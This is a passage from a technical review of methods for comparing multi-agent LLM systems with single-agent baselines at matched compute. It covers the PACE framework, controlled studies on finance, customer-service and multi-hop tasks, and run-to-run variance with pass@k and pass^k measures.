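### Resources and the directional rule

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, turns this kind of comparison into a general procedure called Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation. Evaluators log six resources for both systems:

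1. thinking tokens, which the model generates while reasoning before it answers;
2. total tokens, both read and written;
3. money;
4. delay;
5. independent samples, meaning attempts made without sight of one another;
6. calls to external tools and verifiers, such as search engines, compilers and unit tests.

Two different designs can't match on all six resources, so before seeing any results, the evaluators declare which ones they will match, and they report the rest. The baseline may be any system in which no attempt uses another attempt's output and a fixed rule, such as a vote, produces the final answer. It can be a single agent that checks and revises its own work, or a vote over several such agents.

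PACE sorts baselines into four categories. Category B contains sampled baselines, and category C contains matched baselines, which get the same amount of a resource declared in advance.

| Category | Baseline | What a win over it can show |
|---|---|---|
| A | One attempt | The whole system does better than one attempt, for whatever reason |
| B | Several independent attempts, with no check that resources are equal | The system does better than this much repetition, though it may have used more resources |
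| C | A single agent under the same declared limit | The system does better under that limit |
| D | Single-agent results at many budgets, forming a curve | The system does better at the budget it actually used |

Under the directional rule, the baseline and the multi-agent system don't have to use exactly the same amount of the declared resource. A comparison can support a claim of a gain from cooperation only if the baseline used at least as much as the multi-agent system, and it can rule out a gain only if the baseline used no more.

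Suppose a debate uses 12,000 tokens and a vote uses 5,000. If the vote does at least as well, the debate has no advantage to explain, because a single agent given the other 7,000 tokens could always ignore them. If the debate does better, the extra tokens might be the reason, so the result doesn't show whether cooperation helped. In the Choi comparison, the vote also uses only part of what the debate uses. Debate's overall loss therefore counts against it, but the six pairs in which debate won don't show whether cooperation or extra computation was responsible.

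Even if a system beats a baseline with more resources, a better single-agent design might have done as well.

### How many attempts equal a debate?

To apply the rule to tokens, an evaluator needs to know how many single attempts cost as much as one multi-agent run. Suppose one attempt reads a prompt of *c* tokens and writes an answer of ℓ tokens. In a debate, each agent makes one such call per round. From the second round on, it also reads the other agents' latest answers. Dividing the total by the cost of one attempt gives

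$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r, \qquad r = \frac{\ell}{c + \ell}$$

*k* is the number of independent attempts that use the same number of tokens, *K* is the number of agents, *T* is the number of rounds and *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. The first term covers the agents' own calls. The second term covers reading, since each of the *K* agents reads *K* − 1 answers in each of *T* − 1 rounds.

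In the invented comparison, which the three-agent framework won by 62 tasks to 57, let the agents work in two rounds, and let a quarter of an attempt's tokens be in the answer, so *K* = 3, *T* = 2 and *r* = 0.25:

$$k = 3 \times 2 + 1 \times 3 \times 2 \times 0.25 = 7.5$$

With a prompt of 1,500 tokens and an answer of 500, one attempt uses 2,000 tokens, while the framework uses 15,000 per task. The team gave the single agent less than a seventh of the framework's tokens. Matching the framework would take 7.5 attempts, so the directional rule decides how to round. The single agent needs eight attempts if the team wants to claim a gain for the framework, and seven if a critic wants to rule one out.

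The published totals aren't enough to calculate what seven attempts would achieve, so someone has to run the attempts. If the agent had a 57% chance of solving each task and each task had two possible answers, a vote over seven attempts would solve about 65 tasks and beat the framework. But the vote would still solve only 57 if the agent always solved the same 57 tasks and always failed the other 43.

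The formula applies to one way of passing messages. If every agent reads all the messages from all earlier rounds, including its own, the example comes to 8.25 attempts, and computation rises with the square of the number of rounds. Agents that use tools may also reread a growing history at each step. It's safer to count the tokens in the logs, as PACE recommends, and to use the formula for planning.

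### Choosing among several attempts

Voting works only if attempts can give the same answer. Two correct fixes for a software bug may have almost no lines in common, so seven attempts could produce seven different patches with one vote each. In that case, the baseline needs a selector, a procedure that picks one attempt to submit.

A selector can run tests and keep a patch that passes, or use a fixed similarity measure to pick the attempt closest to all the others, as PACE's software does. It can also be one more model call that reads all the attempts and chooses or combines them. By PACE's definitions, this last kind is already a very small multi-agent system, because one call reads what other calls wrote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends this kind of selector, using an equal number of tokens, as the baseline for systems that produce free-form work over several rounds. If a framework can't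 beat a single round of selection, its further rounds are hard to justify.

The framework and the baseline must have the same selector. If the framework's reviewing agent can run the unit tests and the baseline can't, the comparison mostly measures the value of the tests. PACE describes a case of unequal tools on the SMFR benchmark, where a hand-designed multi-agent system scored 96.5% and a vote over five attempts scored 57.0%. The system had specialised tools and verifiers that the baseline lacked, so the 39-point gap is weak evidence about the effect of cooperation.

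The selector also can't use the benchmark's hidden grader. Counting a task as solved if any of seven attempts passes the hidden tests would give the baseline information that no user will have. An agent can't book the same flight seven times and then pick the best booking, so for tasks that change the outside world, the evaluator has to run each attempt in its own copy of the environment and submit only the selected one. A company without such copies couldn't use this baseline.

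### What PACE's audit found

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied these categories to nine published studies with 516 multi-agent configurations. Five of the studies report both a single attempt and a sampled baseline, which gives 318 paired comparisons. The multi-agent system beat the single attempt in 123 of them, but in 53 of those 123 it did not beat the sampled baseline. Only 15 of those 53 wins over the single attempt clearly exceeded chance, so many of the 53 were weak evidence even of an advantage over a single attempt.

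Across eight studies with sampled or matched baselines, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average, and they failed to come out ahead in 74% of 474 comparisons. The directional rule sorts all 516 configurations as follows:

| Result | Configurations |
|---|---|
| A baseline with no more of a known resource, or under the same limit, did at least as well | 356 |
| The system won under an equal limit or at lower cost | 51 |
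| Undetermined | 109 |

The average deficit was 5.1 points against sampled baselines and 1.2 points against matched ones. The smaller figure is more direct evidence about cooperation because the researchers controlled a resource, but it comes from only two studies. Kim and colleagues matched the number of iterations, and Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, matched thinking tokens.

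PACE is a preprint by one author, who chose the nine studies without a systematic search. Six are sceptical audits, written to test whether multi-agent gains are real, so the 4.2-point average deficit can't be taken as an estimate for the whole literature. One study supplies 180 of the 516 configurations, and without it the average deficit falls to 2.9 points. The few positive results have problems too. One comes from a paper presenting its own framework, which a later study found slightly behind the sampled baseline.

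The range of tasks is also narrow. Only 62 of the 474 comparisons come from software and web-browsing benchmarks, and most of the rest use single-reply questions. The audit gives good reason to distrust a win over a single attempt, but it's much weaker evidence about long tasks.

### A controlled test at equal tokens

PACE also includes a new experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. Its main part uses 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of specialist knowledge. Five copies of the model debated for three rounds. For the baseline, the model answered each question 16 times independently, which gave a curve of voting accuracy against tokens. In another design, mixture-of-agents, five agents read all the first answers and wrote new ones, which a final agent combined.

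| System | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40.8% | 1,172 |
| Vote over 16 attempts | 58.1% | 13,982 |
| Debate | 56.7% | 19,571 |
| Debate with irrelevant messages | 55.0% | 19,144 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 50.8% | 13,409 |

Debate beat a single attempt by almost 16 points, which would look like a strong result in a paper with only that baseline. It was 1.5 points behind the vote, with a 95% interval from 6.5 points behind to 3.5 ahead. This makes a large advantage over the vote unlikely in this setting, though it doesn't show that debate is worse. Mixture-of-agents was 7.2 points behind the vote at equal tokens, and the whole interval for that difference was below zero.

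In the irrelevant-message control, the agents received text from other questions, cut or repeated to the length of the real messages. Accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, so most of debate's gain over one attempt didn't depend on what the agents told each other. Real debate also made the agents more likely to agree on a wrong answer. All five did so on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent attempts.

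The table somewhat understates the single attempt's performance. In 16% of its calls, the output contained no usable answer, often because it reached the length limit, and the scoring counted these as wrong. The debate's rate was about 4%. This difference makes it even harder to credit the 16-point gain over one attempt to cooperation.

A second task was meant to favour communication. Five agents had to choose the right one of four candidates. They all saw four shared facts that pointed to a wrong candidate, and each saw two of six private facts that together pointed to the right one. Debate helped, getting 18.2% right compared with 7.7% for agents voting separately, who had almost no way to find the answer. But random guessing would get 25%, and a single call with all the facts got 92.5% with a thirtieth of the debate's tokens. Every agent mentioned all its private facts in only 6% of cases.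 The model shared information too poorly for the results to show much about cooperation between capable agents.

A larger model may behave differently on the main task as well. One of the nine audited studies, by Wunderlich and colleagues, tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. At roughly comparable computation, debate scored 70.0%, mixture-of-agents 71.4%, and a vote over ten attempts 68.7%. Mixture-of-agents scored clearly below the vote with the 8-billion-parameter model and slightly above it with the 70-billion-parameter one. Computation was matched less closely for the larger model, because Sajjadi Mohammadabadi read the match off published cost curves. Neither model is close to those that companies now use for agents.

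### Tokens, money or time

The result of a comparison can depend on which resource is held equal. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) reports that a single agent in its pilot read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Several agents would each read much of the same material, so under a limit on total tokens, duplicated prompts would take up most of their allowance. The paper instead enforces a token limit that excludes input, which it reports separately. This is reasonable for studying designs, but the limit leaves out a cost that customers pay. Providers usually charge less for input than for output, and even less for input they have recently processed, so a customer's bill can't be read from either total tokens or tokens excluding input.

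Money is the obvious measure for a buyer, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that substitutes for it can mislead. A chart from the model developer Mistral used the number of active parameters as a stand-in for cost, which made two models look about equally expensive, but one provider charged twice as much for Mistral's model as for the other. Prices are a poor basis for research on designs because some companies get discounts and because a result should remain valid when a provider changes its rates.

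A system can use fewer tokens and still take longer. In the maintenance competition, multi-agent tasks sent about 63,000 tokens each and took 203 seconds, while the single-agent tasks that used the most tokens sent 244,000 and took 145 seconds. These were different tasks, but they show that token counts can't replace measurements of delay. Independent attempts are easier to run in parallel than cooperating agents, because none has to wait for another's message, even though parallel work is often given as a reason for using several agents. Matching on delay alone would therefore allow the baseline hundreds of simultaneous attempts. None of the nine studies in the audit controlled delay, so they can't show whether several agents reach a given accuracy sooner.

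Comparisons should match systems on the resource that limits the intended user and report their use of the others. For the design question, that resource is usually tokens, with input and output counted separately. For the product question, it is usually money, with a maximum delay if somebody is waiting for the answer.

Comparing systems at a single budget is seldom enough. *AgentBalance* (2025) compares its multi-agent system with competitors at four token budgets and, separately, four delay budgets. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the system scored 71.9% at the tightest token budget, while a competitor called G-Designer scored 61.8%. At the loosest, it scored 88.0% and another competitor, AgentPrune, scored 86.8%. These results are self-reported, but they show how an author could turn a small lead into a large one by choosing the budget.

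The budget should also include the computation used to find the design. In a PACE simulation, a researcher tried 20 multi-agent designs that were no better than the baseline and kept the highest-scoring one. When the researcher did not account for the search, that design appeared to be a real improvement 24.6% of the time. Testing it on fresh tasks reduced this to 2.0%.

### Does matching take away the point of several agents?

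Developers sometimes add agents to spend more computation on a hard problem. If an evaluator then divides a single agent's budget among five agents over three rounds, each call gets less than a fifteenth of it, because messages between agents use some of the budget. The agents may run out before they can do anything useful, and the experiment would provide little evidence about the system as people would use it.

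That is a good argument against shrinking the multi-agent system, but the evaluator can enlarge the baseline instead. The evaluator runs the framework as its developers intended, records what it used, and gives the single agent at least that much. If the framework turns the extra budget into better results and the single agent can't, the framework deserves credit. This may well happen, because adding votes brings diminishing returns. In PACE's experiment, going from one attempt to 16 raised accuracy by about 17 points, and going from 16 to 24 raised it by only about one more. A framework that kept improving at that point would soon overtake the vote.

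Choosing a baseline is harder when the information is split among agents. A set of documents may be too long for one model's context window, or a company may not let one agent see two clients' files. A single agent that sees everything would then be an unrealistic baseline, and a vote among agents that each see one part may have no chance of succeeding, as in PACE's second task. PACE runs both baselines. Comparison with the vote shows whether exchanging messages helps under the restriction, and comparison with the single agent shows how much the restriction lowers performance. If the documents would fit into one context window, the second result matters more, because the developer could drop the other agents and give one agent all the files.

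## What do controlled comparisons of one agent and several find?

Most of the comparisons above use questions that a model can answer in one reply. Cooperation is more likely to help on long tasks, where agents can search different sources or catch a mistake before it spreads. Kim and colleagues ran a controlled test on such tasks, comparing a single agent with the four multi-agent arrangements described earlier (teams, for short) while keeping the prompts and tools the same. They tested up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 configurations.

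### Gains where the work divides

The table shows average success rates on the four benchmarks with at least 50 tasks. The changes are relative to the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Change, best team | Change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 50 | 34.9% | 63.1%, coordinator | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 100 | 31.8% | 34.7%, peers | +9.2% | −35% |
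| Workbench (office tasks) | 100 | 62.9% | 66.4%, peers | +5.6% | −11% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 100 | 56.8% | 34.6%, mixture | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The other two benchmarks had only 20 tasks each. On SWE-bench Verified, all four teams scored 2.1% to 14.9% below the single agent. On Terminal-Bench, independent agents scored 1.7% above the single agent, and the coordinated team scored 19.2% below it.

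Relative changes are easy to misread. The 80.8% gain on Finance Agent is a rise of 28 percentage points, from 34.9% to 63.1%. The 70.0% loss on PlanCraft is a fall of 40 points, from 56.8% to 17.0%. The loss is therefore larger than the gain in percentage points, although it is smaller as a relative change.

Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to the structure of the tasks. A question about a merger splits into parts that agents can research at the same time. One agent reads the news about regulation, another reads the company's filings, a third studies the effect on operations, and the coordinator combines their findings. The single agent went through the sources in turn and covered less. Crafting a wall in Minecraft doesn't split up like this. The coordinator still assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, but only the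 third had useful work to do, because the lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on reading the trajectories. The paper's numerical complexity score, which is intended partly to capture how much each step depends on earlier ones, is almost the same for the two benchmarks (0.41 for Finance Agent and 0.42 for PlanCraft).

Much of the gain on Finance Agent may not need cooperation. Independent agents, which never exchange messages, still scored about 20 points (57%) above the single agent. Adding a coordinator raised the score by roughly another 8 points. Broader parallel search therefore explains most of the improvement, and a single agent with a larger budget and instructions to search more widely might have matched some of it.

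The budgets were also less equal than the paper suggests. Kim and colleagues capped total iterations and describe all systems as matched at about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but single agents took 7.2 turns on average and coordinated teams took 27.7. The paper also reports that single agents had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens, although the two had almost the same success rate (46.6% and 46.3%). The coordinated teams must therefore have used about three times as many tokens. Under PACE's directional rule, the losses on PlanCraft still count against the teams, but extra computation may explain part of the gain on Finance Agent.

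### How far to trust the 45% threshold

The study's best-known practical advice is that adding agents stops paying once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The figure comes from a regression in which the effect of adding agents depends on the single agent's score, *P*:

$$\text{effect of more agents} = 0.040 - 0.236\,P$$

*P* is measured in standard deviations from its average. The effect reaches zero at *P* = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a score of about 45%. This conversion is rough, because a *P* of 0.17 should correspond to a score above the single-agent average of about 46%. A bigger problem is that the 0.040 has a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the data give little evidence about where the effect crosses zero or whether agents help at an average score.

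Kim and colleagues call falling returns their most robust finding, but that claim depends on the −0.236 term, which does not survive their strictest correction. The term that does survive is the single agent's score on its own, which shows that teams also do well on tasks where one agent does well.

The full regression also has limited predictive power. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, meaning it explains about 37% of the variation in success among configurations held out of the fitting. A simpler version that uses only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the paper's detailed measures of coordination add very little. The regression is better at ranking arrangements on benchmarks used in the fitting, where it identifies the best one in 87% of held-out cases.

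These numbers changed between versions of the preprint. An earlier version, with 180 configurations on four benchmarks, reported an R² of 0.513, and 0.89 for predicting a benchmark left out of the fitting. A later version added two benchmarks, and the 0.513 fell to 0.373. That version describes predicting success rates on a new benchmark as a challenge. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle.

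For 15 of 16 pairs of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the rule did correctly predict whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent. But with 20 tasks per pair, each score is uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction.

Noise of this size can also make a team seem to help less as the single agent improves. Suppose a single agent and a team both have a true success rate of 50% in every test. If the team scores 50% each time, it seems to lose 10 points when the single agent scores 60% by luck, and to gain 10 when the single agent scores 40%. Plotting the team's gain against the single agent's score then gives a downward slope, even though the two systems are equally good. Yang and Shi prove this in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*. In their own test, they avoid the problem by measuring each model's capability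 on different tasks from those used to measure the gain.

### Agents that talk to customers

Yang and Shi tested the threshold on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. They ran six models on 50 tasks from each domain, with three attempts per task. In their team, a coordinator talked to the customer, a second agent operated the database and a third advised on company policy. For each model and domain, they found how many written tokens were enough for three-quarters of the single agent's conversations, and allowed the team four times that number.

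Thirteen pairs of model and domain passed the checks for technical faults. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of them and tied in the other. In the main analysis, which covers 12 pairs, the team scored 28 percentage points lower on average (95% interval 12 to 44). In two pairs the single agent scored clearly below 45%, so the threshold predicted a gain from using a team, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower.

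About three-quarters of the average loss came from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens. With Gemini 3 Flash on telecom, the single agent succeeded in 91% of attempts and the team in 11%. Yang and Shi removed the token limit for the two pairs below 45%. The team then matched the single agent in one pair, using 5.5 times as many tokens, and remained 10 points behind in the other.

The team also had a design fault. Its coordinator planned database changes without seeing the descriptions of the database tools. Only 25% of its orders were carried out as issued, and 13% named a tool that didn't exist. Showing it the descriptions raised the share carried out as issued to 72% in a trial of only 18 orders, but Yang and Shi did not rerun the main experiment with this fix. They disclose the problem as a departure from their registered plan. The results are therefore strong evidence against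 this particular team but weaker evidence against teams in general.

As an extra control, Yang and Shi had one agent follow the team's routine of planning and reviewing each step, with the same token limit but in a single context. On telecom with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, this agent succeeded in 36% of attempts, compared with 34% for the ordinary single agent and 12% for the team. So planning and reviewing did no harm in this test. The team's lower success rate came from dividing the work or from hiding the tool descriptions from the coordinator.

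One result favoured the team. On airline tasks with GPT-5 nano, the team scored 10 points higher than the single agent (95% interval 1 to 19) when GPT-4.1 simulated the customer instead of GPT-5.2. This was one of many comparisons, and the effect of changing the simulated customer could not be distinguished from noise.

### What a message leaves out

The trouble with the database tools is an extreme case of something that happens in every team: an agent that reads a message knows less than the agent that wrote it. Tran and Kiela turn this into a general argument. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything that a single agent can see, and *M* the messages that a team's agents write on the basis of *C*. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

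$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

Here, *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. To see why this favours the single agent, suppose a team has a rule for working out the answer from the messages. A single agent with the full context could write the same messages to itself and apply the same rule. Its lowest possible error rate therefore can't be higher than the team's.

The argument is about the best possible use of the context, but real models overlook facts in long or noisy contexts. Tran and Kiela acknowledge that a well-organised team might then recover more of those facts than a single agent does. The argument also assumes that the messages contain nothing from outside *C*. On Finance Agent, each agent runs its own searches and may find documents that the single agent never opened, so the inequality doesn't rule out the gain there.

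Tran and Kiela tested the idea on questions from the FRAMES and MuSiQue datasets that require chaining several facts. They used Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The single agent and each team had the same budget of thinking tokens, which the single agent used in one go and the team divided among its members. They tried five team designs, including debate and a sequence in which each agent passes its result to the next.

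With only 100 thinking tokens, too few for useful reasoning, teams scored higher than the single agent, with debate averaging 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0%, debate 38.0% and the sequence 37.6%. Tran and Kiela conclude that at every budget above the smallest, the single agent was either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best, and that it used fewer thinking tokens.

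Tran and Kiela's test for "indistinguishable" is lenient, because it counts two systems as tied whenever their 95% intervals overlap, which can happen even when the difference is statistically significant. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 500-token budget, for instance, the single agent scored 60.0% on FRAMES, while debate and the sequence both scored 66.0%. But they also found that a single Gemini call tends to show much less thinking than its budget allows, while a team's several calls show more in total, so the six-point gap could reflect more thinking rather than better organisation.

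### No difference detected

Two systems can also appear tied because the test was too small to detect a difference between them. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic, all running on the same 7-billion-parameter model. An automated search rewrote each system's prompts and kept the versions that worked better. The final test used 134 household tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation.

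Dylan and colleagues compared a team of agents with a single agent under two definitions of an equal budget. When both had the same number of model calls for the prompt search, the team solved 103 tasks and the single agent 101. When both had the same number of practice attempts, which gave the team two to three times as many calls, each solved 99. The first budget applied only to the search, although the paper uses the phrase "equal inference cost". In the final test, the team made 32.2 calls per task and the single agent 18.0.

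The difference of two tasks has a p-value of 0.80, which means that chance alone would often produce a gap at least this large, but the systems may still differ. The team solved nine tasks that the single agent failed, and the reverse was true of seven. A rough 95% interval from these counts runs from 4 percentage points in the single agent's favour to 7 in the team's. To support a claim of no difference, the whole interval would have to lie within a margin that the researchers had declared too small to matter. This experiment hasn't ruled out a five-point gain from using the team, which could matter to a buyer.

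The same caution applies when the team scores lower. On 80 tasks from WebShop, a simulated online shop, the team averaged 0.185 and the single agent averaged 0.245 (p = 0.12). Yang and Shi's test of falling returns is also inconclusive. They estimate that the team loses another 0.41 points for each extra point of model capability, but the interval runs from a loss of 1.51 to a gain of 0.68.

There is still good reason to pick the single agent over the team of agents in Dylan and colleagues' comparison, because the team made 1.8 times as many calls without a demonstrated gain. The evidence for improving prompts was also stronger than the evidence for adding agents. The prompt search raised the number of tasks the single agent solved from 88 to 101, a statistically significant improvement.

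### When several agents help

The evidence that several agents outperform one is strongest for tasks whose work can be divided among them. The gain on Finance Agent appeared with models from all three companies and in all four arrangements of agents. Information can also be divided among agents, for example when the documents are too long for one agent to use well.

A second condition is a checker that catches mistakes. Kim and colleagues counted how often agents failed to use a fact established earlier. Single agents failed to in about 16% to 25% of cases, independent agents in 24% and coordinated teams in 8%. Yang and Shi cite a study by Kang and colleagues in which a checker that read the customer's conversation raised the share of airline tasks solved on all four attempts by 6 to 12 percentage points. That comparison did not match budgets.

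Other checkers did not help. The planner and critic in Dylan and colleagues' team ran hundreds of times without changing the executor's decisions, and the search left both with empty custom prompts. The policy adviser in Yang and Shi's team did not measurably reduce wrong changes to the database. A checker probably needs something the worker lacks, such as test results or a stronger model, but Dylan and colleagues' critic used the same small model as the executor.

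Agents should also help each other more if they make different mistakes, since copies of one model can't correct an error that they all make. The evidence is mixed, and using different models doesn't guarantee that their errors differ enough to matter. On BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues let strong and weak models from the same company debate as peers. The mixed Anthropic team scored 47%, compared with 37% for strong models alone. OpenAI's mixed team gained 3 points and Google's lost 1. Across a wider set of mixtures, peer teams gained 2 points on average, mostly because of the stronger model, while coordinated teams were 12.6 points worse than teams of only the strong model.

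Other comparisons also favour groups of agents, but they are weaker evidence that cooperation helps. According to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, a group of specialised agents built on Llama 3.1 improved from 15.9% to 57% on a set of maths problems after practice, while a single agent on the same model scored 51.9%. The institute's groups had 10 to 17 agents, so extra computation may explain the five-point lead. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, by Hu, Jiang and colleagues, reports that teams of agents produced more creative ideas than single agents on six problem-solving tasks. That is a good reason to try several agents for brainstorming, but weak evidence that they would complete more tasks.

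### When they get in the way

Messages take up a growing share of the budget as a team grows. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns and found that turns increase faster than the number of agents. On that curve, going from three agents to six would roughly triple the turns. They conclude that under a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team has more than three or four agents.

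Agents that share one piece of work can also undermine each other. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes an experiment in which leading coding agents lost nearly half their capability when two of them split a job. Even with separate subtasks, two programmers whose changes have to fit together each need to know what the other is doing.

Errors can spread in the same way, but one measure of this is easy to misread. Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and coordinated teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the trajectories, how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more tasks fail. If a single agent already fails more than half its tasks, a team can't fail 17 times as often. The paper puts the amplification in failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3 times. It still makes sense that independent agents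 amplify errors more, because only the coordinated teams check results before combining them.

In the invented comparison, the single agent's 57% is above the 45% threshold, but the threshold is too uncertain to outweigh a measured result. If the tasks resemble financial research, the three-agent framework may well lead because its agents found more together than one could. If each step depends on the last, as in PlanCraft, the lead more likely comes from extra computation or luck. The researchers could test this by sorting the 100 tasks, before running either system, into those that can be divided among agents and those that can't, and then checking whether the lead comes from the first group.

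## How many repeated runs does a comparison need?

Even with matched conditions and a fair baseline, the systems in the invented comparison might not score 62 and 57 again, because an unchanged system's score varies from run to run. The number of runs a comparison needs depends on how large that variation is, how small a difference matters, and whether the claim covers only the tasks tested or similar ones too.

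### Why the same system scores differently

Some of the variation between runs comes from the way a model generates text. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, but runs can still differ because computers round the results of additions. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and the order can depend on how many requests the server processes in a batch. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that small change can affect which one ranks first. The environment adds more variation, for example when a command times out on a busy machine.

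In a long task, small differences grow because the model reads everything it has already written before choosing the next token. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two attempts to fix the same bug in Django, a web framework, using the same model at temperature 0. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one agent planned to search for a particular class, and the other planned to check the source code. The first agent searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

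To measure the effect on scores, Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open models in two scaffolds, at each model's usual temperature and at 0. They ran each of these 12 configurations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 trajectories. The table shows the average score and the standard deviation between runs. About two-thirds of runs fall within one standard deviation of the average.

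| Model | Scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

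The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that much variation, two single runs of the same system will differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time, so a 2-point lead from one run of each system is weak evidence that the leading system is better.

Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the variation in any of the six pairs. The measured variation rose in four, though ten runs are too few to show a real increase. Temperature 0 can also change which scaffold scores higher. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other, so the scaffold that had led by 3 points ended up narrowly behind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. A model that answers one question correctly 60%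 of the time and another 40% of the time may start always getting the first right and the second wrong, which turns variation between runs into variation between tasks.

Large differences don't need many runs. Devstral-2 scored almost 29 points higher in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym, and any two runs would have shown it. (The result doesn't show that nano-agent has the better design, because it allowed 500 tool calls and R2E-Gym allowed 100.)

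### Succeeding once or succeeding every time

With several attempts at each task, evaluators can report more than an average. The usual score, pass@1, is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all *k* succeed is pass^k. If an agent made *m* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeeded, the estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

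For each task, the formulas count the ways to choose *k* attempts from the *m*. If 5 of 10 attempts succeeded and *k* is 2, there are 45 possible pairs of attempts. Ten pairs contain two failures and ten contain two successes, so pass@2 is 1 − 10/45, or 0.78, and pass^2 is 10/45, or 0.22. Treating 50% as the exact success rate would give 0.75 and 0.25, but 5 out of 10 is only an estimate of that rate, and the counting formulas correct for this. The benchmark's figure is the average over its tasks.

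Two systems with the same pass@1 can be very different to use. A system that always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@5 and a pass^5 of 60%, while one with a 60% chance on every task has a pass@5 of 99% and a pass^5 of 8%. Real agents fall in between. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%.

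*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends the measure that treats failure as it would be treated in the intended use. If a developer has thorough tests and can discard bad patches, pass@k describes what the developer will get. Without a reliable way to recognise a success, pass@k overstates the result, for the same reason that a sampled baseline can't use the hidden grader to choose an attempt. If every failure reaches a customer, pass^k is the better measure because it reflects consistency, which is one part of reliability. For the average result of a single attempt, pass@1 is enough. Both frameworks need the same *k*, whichever measure the researchers choose.

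### Noise between runs and a limited set of tasks

If a team ran the invented benchmark a thousand times, it would know almost exactly how well each system does on those 100 tasks. It still wouldn't know how the systems would do on another 100 tasks of the same kind. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, write the variance of a score (the square of its standard deviation) as the sum of two parts:

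$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)$$

*N* is the number of tasks and *R* is the number of attempts at each. The first term, σ*b*², measures how much the true success rate varies between tasks. The second, μ*w*, measures how much the result varies between attempts at the same task. More attempts per task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

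Zhou and colleagues gave 99 recent programming problems to 16 models, with two prompts and five attempts each. On average, a model either passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so repeating them added little information. Compared with a single attempt, unlimited repeats would have narrowed the uncertainty about a model's score by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. With the uncertainty calculated correctly, 12 of 15 pairs of adjacent models on the leaderboard had scores too close to tell them apart. The models answered each problem in a single reply at a low temperature, and agents may vary more.

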